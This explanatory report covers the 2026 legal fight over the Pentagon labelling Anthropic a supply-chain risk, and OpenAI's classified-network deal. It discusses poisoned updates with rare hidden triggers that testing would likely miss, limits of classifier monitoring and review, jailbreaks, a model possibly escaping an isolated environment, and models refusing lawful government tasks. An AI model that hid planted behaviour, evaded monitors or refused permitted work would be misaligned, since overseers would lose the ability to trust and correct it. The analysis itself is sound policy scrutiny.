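The government's technical case rested on a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could "disable its technology", or change the model's behaviour during a military operation, if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

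The D.C. Circuit asked both sides to explain how Claude operates once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic answered in its 22 April brief that, on classified systems, it has no access to the model, can't see how anyone uses it, and has no technical means to disable, alter or influence it. Axios' news report on the filing, *Anthropic*, summarized this as the company having no "kill switch".

Anthropic has much more control over its public service, which it runs itself. The comparison below uses the company's evidence in the two cases.

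| What the developer might want to do | Public Claude | Claude on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| See what users type | Possible | Not possible |
| Block a request as it arrives | Possible in some cases | Not possible |
| Change the model | Possible at any time | Only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon must approve |
| Switch the model off | Possible | Not possible |
| Shape its behaviour by training it before release | Possible | Possible |

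A delivered copy of Claude is a fixed set of weights on someone else's server. Answering questions doesn't change those weights, so the copy can't drift as Michael described. Anthropic also can't send it a small correction, as a software company might for a word processor. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the Pentagon's tests again.

The evidence for all this came from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon and its contractors run the networks and were in a good position to contradict them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government offered nothing to rebut the statements, and Michael's memo did not identify any technical means by which Anthropic could interfere. The statements also fit how an air gap works, since a command to switch off a model has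 to travel over some connection, and an air-gapped network has none to the developer.

Anthropic limited its claim to "existing arrangements", under which partner companies put Claude on the networks. A developer with its own cleared staff or filters inside a network could have more control. Anthropic also acknowledged that it can influence the behaviour of its models, though "only prior to operational deployment". This leaves training, the last row of the table, as a means of control, and it became the centre of the dispute.

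### From a remote switch to distrust of the supplier

The government's account of the danger changed within weeks. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risks of model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

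The government now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivery so that it followed the company's "moral and policy judgments" instead of its users' instructions. This argument is better than the first one because the air gap doesn't limit what Anthropic can build into a model during training, before it reaches a classified network. The government also said the risk existed whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation just by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

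In its April brief, Anthropic pointed out that Hegseth had called it a threat while ordering it to keep providing Claude for up to six months. That order is hard to reconcile with Michael's fear of a sudden shutdown. It fits better with a fear of future versions, since the Pentagon could keep using a copy it had already tested and refuse to install anything newer. But that fear gave the Pentagon little reason to act before hearing Anthropic's response because, as Lin noted, the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new model.

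Anthropic also argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly subverted its systems, rather than disputing the terms in public. The argument is persuasive about covert sabotage but less relevant to open restrictions, because Anthropic publicly acknowledges training its values into its models.

### The San Francisco judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company "undisputedly lacks" any back door into a deployed model. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't easily inspect. Every frontier model is a black box to some extent, since nobody can work out from its weights how it will answer every question.

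After this concession, only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. The government based that distrust on Anthropic's public criticism, limits on use, and question about an overseas operation, and on the refusals at the CDC in 2025. Lin found nothing in these to suggest that the company would sabotage its own product. The Pentagon had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

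Lin read section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks", but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She reasoned that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to hide an unwanted function in an update, so if distrust alone were enough to exclude a supplier, Hegseth could exclude any he found arrogant or difficult.

The court also found serious faults in the procedure. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had written this one. He said reorganizations had given his office responsibility for AI risks. The government's files contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as ending Anthropic's contracts. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied the company a fair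 chance to respond. She rejected Anthropic's claim that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means.

On the risk of a poisoned update, the judgment depends heavily on what each side had put in evidence. Anthropic showed that testers give each new model prompts resembling the Pentagon's real tasks. The government did not show that such tests would miss a planted flaw. That was enough to decide the case, but it doesn't establish that the tests would work. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of prompts, and testers try *n* prompts chosen at random. Then:

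P(at least one failure appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, then 1,000 tests have about a 63% chance of revealing it. If it misbehaves on one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Someone planting a flaw would presumably choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to type, so Michael had some reason to worry about hidden behaviour. But the same calculation applies to any other supplier's model, which is why the government's concession about black boxes damaged its case so much.

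The day after the judgment, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That phrase fairly describes the contract, which prohibited two uses, but it is misleading about the technology, because Anthropic had no means of enforcing those limits on a classified network.

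### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three appeals judges seemed more interested in how Claude behaves than in whether Anthropic could access it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable." Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

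On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the section 4713 designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the central reason was the restrictions Anthropic "encodes" into Claude to keep it from performing certain tasks. A supplier can restrict its model in this way without a remote switch.

The D.C. Circuit described two forms of this training. Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing specific tasks, such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the court that these principles include weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting "individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained on principles this broad may refuse a request that no specific rule covers, and its users can't always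 predict when it will. The Pentagon might reasonably wonder, for example, how a model trained to respect privacy would respond to a lawful intelligence task.

The court also relied on past refusals of government users' requests, although the opinion's opening summary does not identify them. The best-documented refusals, at the CDC, involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov. In San Francisco, Lin had found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

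To uphold the designation, the majority also had to decide whether openly restricting a product can count as "manipulating" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. On the majority's reading, neither word requires a bad motive. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", and said judges owed the Pentagon more deference on national security.

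Henderson read the same words together with the law's history and concluded that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Her objection is strong, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making nerve gas. If any such refusal "denies" a function and motive doesn't matter, the definition could cover most of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a supplier was necessary, but this requirement gives the supplier little protection if judges defer to that finding. On the other side, Congress wrote "any person" into section 4713 where the earlier law has "an adversary", and an officer whose model refuses an urgent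 task is in the same trouble whatever the developer's motive.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. The finding about motive is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of retaliation, although she was judging a wider set of actions, including Trump's order to every federal agency.

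The two rulings are compatible on control. Lin found that Anthropic can't interfere with a delivered model, and the D.C. Circuit found that the company can build restrictions into a model before delivery. Both findings agree with what Anthropic had told the courts. The D.C. ruling had more effect on the Pentagon's own use of Claude, because one valid designation was enough to exclude the model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the San Francisco judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because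 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The petition was still pending when Morse's article appeared on 20 November. The government had also appealed Lin's temporary order from March to another appeals court, which paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. ruling.

### What an air gap does to a trained-in refusal

An intelligence analyst using Claude on a Secret network might ask which of several foreign chemical plants could produce nerve gas. The question is legitimate, but it resembles ones that Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse, so Claude may refuse it too.

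Anthropic doesn't learn of the question and sends no instruction. The answer depends on the text and the weights, which are both already inside the network, so connecting the server to the internet or isolating it further would not change the answer. When staff move the weights across an air gap, the model keeps everything it learned in training, including its refusals.

An air gap can therefore protect the Pentagon from one of the two dangers in Michael's memo, a command from Anthropic to disable Claude during an operation. It doesn't address the other, which is that Claude might tend to refuse requests or have a hidden flaw that somebody planted during training. It may also make an unwanted refusal harder to fix than it was at the CDC, because Anthropic can't see the question Claude refused unless it has cleared staff inside the network.

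An agency worried about refusals has other remedies. It can test a model on its own tasks before relying on it, ask the developer for a version that refuses less, or keep a second model available. If it holds the weights and the licence allows it, it can also train the model further. The Pentagon had already used the first two remedies with Claude Gov. It eventually excluded Anthropic, which made it depend instead on the training choices of other companies, whose models the government conceded are also black boxes.

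The government's worry about Claude's behaviour was real, and it makes this case unusual among the classified deployments. The Pentagon mainly feared that a useful system would refuse instructions, which a stronger barrier around the system would not prevent. This is almost the reverse of the danger that Bostrom and others discussed when they proposed keeping AI in a box, which was that a powerful system would do things nobody had asked for. The poisoned update is closer to that older fear, since a model with a hidden flaw might do active harm. Even there, the government blamed the developer's intentions and did not suggest that Claude had developed aims of its own.

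The Pentagon ordered Claude removed from all its systems and networks, including unclassified ones, and made no exception for isolated networks. If the Pentagon had wanted to contain the model, it might have allowed Claude only on air-gapped networks.

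## OpenAI's 2026 agreement: developer safeguards inside a classified cloud

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic, OpenAI reached an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. On those networks, Anthropic had relied mainly on training and two written prohibitions. OpenAI said it would also keep its developer safeguards running, meaning the filters, monitoring and staff that a developer uses in addition to training the model. Many of these safeguards require the developer to see what users do, which is difficult from outside an isolated network.

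### The agreement in OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its explanation the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system.

The contract text that OpenAI quoted is more qualified. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", essentially the term Anthropic had refused. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause would not require human control of a weapon if those rules did not. The system also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules. The contract prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

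OpenAI put more weight on how it would deliver the model. The Pentagon uses it through a cloud service and gets no copy to run on "edge" devices, which are computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. OpenAI keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the safeguards around the model, which include classifiers that score prompts or answers for signs of misuse. It promised not to supply models without safety training. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the system, and cleared OpenAI safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

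According to OpenAI, the cloud-only rule makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model on the device. That may be true of a drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a working data link could take instructions from a distant data centre. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) noted that cloud networks could also run automated decision-making, although they are easier to control or cut off. It also described a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms in which OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy.

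Altman soon admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed" (Ha, *OpenAI reveals more details about its agreement with the Pentagon*). After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. The amendment bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought.

OpenAI added that the Pentagon had ruled out use by its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), and that serving them would require "a new agreement". Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) quotes Altman calling it "a follow-on modification" to the contract, which sounds easier to obtain. The exclusion applies only to this agreement, and intelligence agencies could already get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Top Secret cloud.

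### Which safeguards survive isolation

OpenAI described its safeguards only in outline. The last two columns below therefore combine its account with the usual rules of a classified network.

| Safeguard | Public ChatGPT | Classified cloud | Who performs it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Apply to every request | Apply to every request | Nobody has to act |
| Classifiers that block requests | OpenAI runs them | Can run beside the model | OpenAI, by its own account |
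| Updates to classifiers | OpenAI installs them when it likes | Slower, and may need approval | OpenAI prepares them, and cleared staff install them |
| Reading flagged conversations | OpenAI's reviewers | Only for people with clearance and a need to know | Cleared OpenAI staff if the Pentagon agrees, otherwise officials |
| Finding patterns across many users | OpenAI, across its whole service | Only within the network, and only if it keeps records | The same people |
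| Suspending an account | OpenAI, immediately | Someone inside has to do it | Probably the Pentagon or the cloud's operator |

Blocking still works well on a classified network because a classifier, like the model, needs no internet connection. If OpenAI's classifiers can stop requests on a Secret network, the company has a control there that Anthropic lacked, since Claude Gov's monitor could only score prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The California court found otherwise, and its findings are better evidence because they draw on sworn statements.

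Keeping the classifiers up to date is harder. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. On the public service, OpenAI can collect these prompts and train a better classifier on them. On a classified network the prompts may be secret, so OpenAI would have to rely on cleared staff or unclassified imitations.

Surveillance may be the hardest misuse to detect. An analyst who asks the model to summarize one person's movements from phone records could be lawfully investigating a foreign spy. If a program sends the same request for 100,000 Americans, each prompt still looks ordinary, and only the number of requests reveals the surveillance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend* made a similar point and assumed that the classified service would retain no data. If so, nobody could count the requests afterward.

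Records would help, but someone has to read them. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is part of prohibited surveillance, and that a classifier flags 90% of these and, by mistake, 1% of all other requests. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are prohibited, and the classifier flags 90 of them
- 999,900 are legitimate, and the classifier flags about 10,000 of them

Fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. OpenAI can assign more reviewers on its public service, but inside the classified network it has only its cleared staff, each of whom also needs permission to see the particular files. Blocking every flagged request without review would stop about 10,000 legitimate tasks, and the Pentagon would probably demand a weaker filter.

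Suspending access also depends on people inside the classified network. A cloud service is easier to switch off than copies on many devices, but it has to be switched off from the customer's side of the air gap. In describing the agreement, OpenAI mentions a right to end the contract but no means of cutting off a user.

OpenAI nevertheless said that its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. It can't do this from its own offices, and although its cleared staff could do some of it if the Pentagon gave them access to prompts and records, they would then depend on the organization they were checking. The later *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships* is more cautious. It accepts that OpenAI's view of highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited" and calls for government officials to oversee high-risk uses, with audit logs and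 misuse classifiers where necessary. This is easier to reconcile with a classified network, but it leaves much of the checking to the government.

### Engineers with the troops, and a redacted section

Contract documents partly show what OpenAI's staff do. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* drew on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lawsuit. The pages begin with the contracts that four AI companies signed in July 2025 and include OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026.

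Under that amendment, OpenAI places engineers within the military to help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. An engineer at one of these headquarters would see far more of how the system is used than Anthropic could see of how Claude was used.

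The released wording assigns these engineers to help users, not to check on them. Tillipman (2026) reports in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Altman told employees at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." An engineer who noticed a prohibited use could describe the classified details only to colleagues with the right clearance and a need to know. Those colleagues might not include the executives who would decide whether to end the contract.

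The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. It might explain who sees the records and what happens when a classifier blocks a request. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received on xAI and Google. But it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so the section's absence is weak evidence that OpenAI obtained oversight terms that the others lack.

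### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported on another document from the lawsuit, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. Its deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The dispute is about whether the version OpenAI accepted included the definition.

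The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the phrase was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

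OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". According to Evans, the Pentagon proposed the phrase in an earlier draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's, because it would still be true if the parties had agreed to the phrase on 6 February and replaced it on 27 February. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised to explain how it was released, but stopped replying.

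Evans's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for such models. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed, though an unredacted copy of the signed P00003 could settle the question. The 27 February contract has the same Mission Models heading, but the government redacted all the text under it. The Intercept disclosed that it has a copyright suit against OpenAI, but the lawyer's confirmation and withdrawal don't depend on the publication's opinion of the company.

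It is also unclear what the phrase would have meant in practice. A low refusal rate could mean that a model has stopped refusing legitimate work, as Anthropic intended with Claude Gov, or that it has stopped refusing prohibited work as well. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably referred to "little or no safeguards". But a model that refused every prohibited request could also have a low rate. If one request in 1,000 crossed a red line and the model refused only those, its refusal rate would be 0.1%.

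In its February account, OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. A model trained to refuse fewer requests could still be consistent with that promise if separate classifiers blocked the prohibited uses, but preventing those uses would then depend more on the classifiers.

### Do the limits permit whatever is lawful?

Critics thought OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and then described them as limits. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cited a source who told The Verge that every term allowed the military to use OpenAI's technology for anything technically legal. Transformer noted that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant.

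OpenAI's staff at first replied that the contract already prohibited analysis of such data, but couldn't point to the clause. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, conceded that the company couldn't stop an agency from buying commercial data. The 2 March amendment was a better answer because it explicitly mentions bought data. According to a New York Times report cited by Transformer, Anthropic had wanted a binding promise on the same subject.

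The word "intentionally" in the amendment leaves some room for interpretation. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, observed that it might exclude information about Americans that turns up during a search for something else. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI’s deal with the Department of Defense* also raises the question of how the wording applies to incidental collection within large datasets. If an analyst searches a bought dataset for a foreign agent and the model also profiles 500 Americans who were nearby, the Pentagon could say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

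Another objection is that the government can change the rules. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in an interview for *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that nothing in the published text would prevent the Pentagon from changing its policies. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but not for the directives on intelligence. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that contract law doesn't usually freeze the law in this way. Without the full contract, OpenAI's reply is plausible for the weapons directive and doubtful for the rest.

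OpenAI could answer that the safety stack matters more than the wording, because a classifier can stop a use before it happens. Tillipman agreed that this might be the most meaningful protection, but asked which term prevails if the stack blocks something lawful. The published text doesn't settle this. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, so the Pentagon would have reason to object to such a block. Altman told staff he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safeguard therefore depends on OpenAI's bargaining position, which would weaken if another supplier offered an equally good model with fewer restrictions.

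If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI would probably learn of it late, and ending the contract would not undo the breach. Mowshowitz's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* goes further, arguing that the contract terms ultimately don't matter because the arrangement rests on trust between the two sides, with the engineers and safety stack as a check. This undervalues the amendment, since an explicit ban gives a Pentagon lawyer a reason to say no before anyone uses the model. But it fairly describes how OpenAI would have to enforce the limits.

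OpenAI's position on weapons has also become more flexible. Its February red line barred any use "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Its later principles allow some uses in targeting and don't require a person to decide on "every discrete system action", as long as people make informed decisions about where, when and against what a system may operate.

### What isolation does to the safeguards

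Isolation helps against outside hackers, but it also makes it easier for users to get away with breaking the rules than on the public service, because fewer people can see their conversations and OpenAI can't close their accounts itself.

A closed network makes it harder for an agent that misbehaves without being directed to to attack computers on the internet, but it can also delay fixes. If OpenAI discovered from public use that a version sometimes deletes files it was told to keep, it could replace that version on its own service right away, while the classified copy might run for weeks until staff tested and installed a new one.

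Isolation therefore probably removes more of OpenAI's safeguards than it adds. OpenAI is trying to make up the loss with cleared staff and local classifiers, which is a more serious attempt than relying on written terms alone. How well this works depends largely on what the redacted oversight section contains and how many cleared people OpenAI has inside.

### Who required the isolation

The Pentagon's rules for secret data required the classified network, as they did for Claude. OpenAI itself asked for the model to stay in a cloud and off devices in the field, so that the company could keep some control over how people use it. The air gap leaves OpenAI with less control than it would have had if it could have served the Pentagon from its own data centres.

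The classified cloud is isolated because the data in it is secret. In August 2026 the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defense official said engineers had built it separately from the commercial model because of the sensitive information it would handle. A former official who had worked on the NSA's tests said the agency looks for ways an attacker might get into the environment, "or the model might escape it". This is a rare sign that the Pentagon also thinks about containing the model, but the test applies to an unclassified platform, so it doesn't explain why secret work needs a separate network.

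On the classified network, the model may do anything lawful that the contract's limits and OpenAI's safety stack allow. OpenAI's account does not list the files, tools or other machines the model can reach, and the contract text OpenAI published does not restrict them.

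## The Pentagon's agreements with several suppliers, and what its users received

Between July 2025 and May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with most of the leading US developers, including the February agreement with OpenAI. Some of these developers' models now run on both the Pentagon's unclassified and classified networks. This makes it possible to compare how one supplier's product works on each, and to estimate what users lose when the network is isolated.

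### What the 2025 contracts bought

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much. The contracts aimed to develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and office work.

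The contract papers that The Intercept obtained describe an arrangement closer to a research partnership than a software purchase. The four companies agreed to build prototypes, give the Pentagon access to their best models, and brief officials on where the technology was heading. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and test questions based on the Pentagon's own tasks.

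This exchange could be especially useful for classified work. A developer usually can't see what users type on a classified network, so it can't learn from the model's failures there. With realistic test questions, the developer can find some of the same failures in its own offices before delivering the next version.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". This is the closest the released papers come to treating the model itself as a source of danger. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that suppliers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and that their forecasts so far had offered little evidence. The Intercept's account does not connect these forecasts to stricter isolation, but the government redacted much of the released text, including descriptions of items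 it later added to the contracts.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War's (2026) strategy memo to senior leaders, dated 9 January, set terms for the use and delivery of AI. Hegseth, who signed it, gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI must meet only the legal standard that applies to military force in general. In a speech that month, which Air University reported, Hegseth said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

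Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told CDAO to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing future models. He made no exception for classified networks. One of the memo's seven priority projects was to offer leading models to all three million staff "at all classification levels".

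Hegseth listed security authorizations among the "blockers" that slow this down. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he asked offices to accept each other's approvals more quickly. He also wanted faster "cross-domain" access, which means moving data between networks of different classification, but he did not propose connecting Secret networks to the internet.

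Hegseth also ranked the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean making a model behave as people intend. If Hegseth meant this, he had considered the danger from the model and decided to move faster anyway. He may have meant only agreement among Pentagon offices.

### Eight companies in May 2026

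On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network reported that Oracle was added after the first announcement that morning.

Of these companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) develop proprietary models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly provide data centres. Reflection is a start-up that plans to release its models' weights, and NVIDIA, best known for its chips, also publishes its own models. Openly available weights suit an isolated network well because no supplier can withdraw them.

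The agreements changed less than one might expect from the number of companies. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to classified use, Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud two years earlier, and AWS had hosted Claude. It was also unclear whether all eight companies had authorization yet, and the Pentagon did not answer when a reporter asked, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

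Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the change "long overdue". She argued that staff who can compare several models' answers will learn sooner that the models make different mistakes. She also wanted training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

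### What Senator Warren asked

On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth that the Pentagon had released almost nothing about the agreements except the lawful-use term. Warren (2026) requested answers by 20 July on matters that included:

- the full text of all eight agreements, and whether any company got terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic
- how officials chose the suppliers, particularly Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model
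- whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets, and how it checks the results
- whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, including data it has bought
- how it tests which supplier's model is most accurate for a given task

OpenAI published part of its contract in February, The Intercept later obtained a redacted version, and the press has quoted a clause from Google's. The terms for the other six companies are still largely unknown, as are the Pentagon's methods for testing the models.

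Warren had good reason to ask about testing, because the Pentagon's announcement gave the number of people using AI as its measure of success, which is little evidence that the answers are right. She also asked about what officials do with the models and how much human control they keep, but not about how the networks are isolated or whether a model might try to get out of one.

### GenAI.mil as a comparison

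GenAI.mil opened for unclassified work on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Gemini. Some staff first learned of it from a message on their screens, and Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the launch was hasty. But use grew quickly. The platform had 1.3 million users by May and more than two million in a single week in September, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

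GenAI.mil is approved only up to IL5, the level for sensitive unclassified data. Gemini models on the platform can check their answers against Google Search, which the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) said makes the answers more reliable. On a Secret network, Gemini models run on air-gapped hardware and can't search the live web.

ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for the platform, arrived on 31 August 2026 along with Grok. Breaking Defense (2026) had reported in February that Grok was already there, but xAI had apparently only signed an agreement in December. ChatGPT Mil has an "Offline Search capability" that staff can refresh with new information, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The name suggests it searches a stored collection instead of the live web. If so, two products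 at the same impact level differ in internet access, and the impact level sets only a minimum for isolation.

Neither company has attributed this difference to the danger of its model. Nextgov reported that the Pentagon wanted a separate version of ChatGPT because its data is sensitive. OpenAI planned to replace the platform's GPT-5.4 model with GPT-5.6 soon, and DefenseScoop's report mentions no new barrier for it. If the Pentagon based isolation on a model's capability, an upgrade like this would be an obvious time to adjust it.

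### How long new models take to arrive

Because these networks are isolated, their users wait longer for new models. The table covers models whose public release date and approximate date of availability on a classified network are both known.

| Model | Public release | On a classified network | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Nearly 14 months |
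| Claude 3 | March 2024 | November 2024, Palantir's IL6 environment | About 8 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | By January 2025, Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | At most about 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | November 2024, Palantir's IL6 environment | At most about 5 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | By August 2025, the Venado supercomputer | At most about 4½ months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | January 2026, Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | About 5 weeks |

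The dates in the table mark different stages. GPT-4 was running in May 2024, but the intelligence agencies did not authorize the service until January 2025, 22 months after the model's public release. The table omits Gemini because Google doesn't give version numbers for it on air-gapped hardware.

The delay has still fallen a great deal, probably because the early projects had to build an entire service and get it approved, whereas Microsoft could add GPT-5.2 to an existing one. Even so, GPT-5.2 would have narrowly missed the 30-day target that Hegseth set six days before Microsoft announced the model's arrival.

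The GenAI.mil rollout suggests that the air gap causes only part of the delay. OpenAI announced the project on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and one of its officials expected to finish in early July. Staff got access at the end of August to a version of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had first released in March. Users of this unclassified platform therefore waited almost six months for the model, much longer than users of the Top Secret cloud had waited for GPT-5.2.

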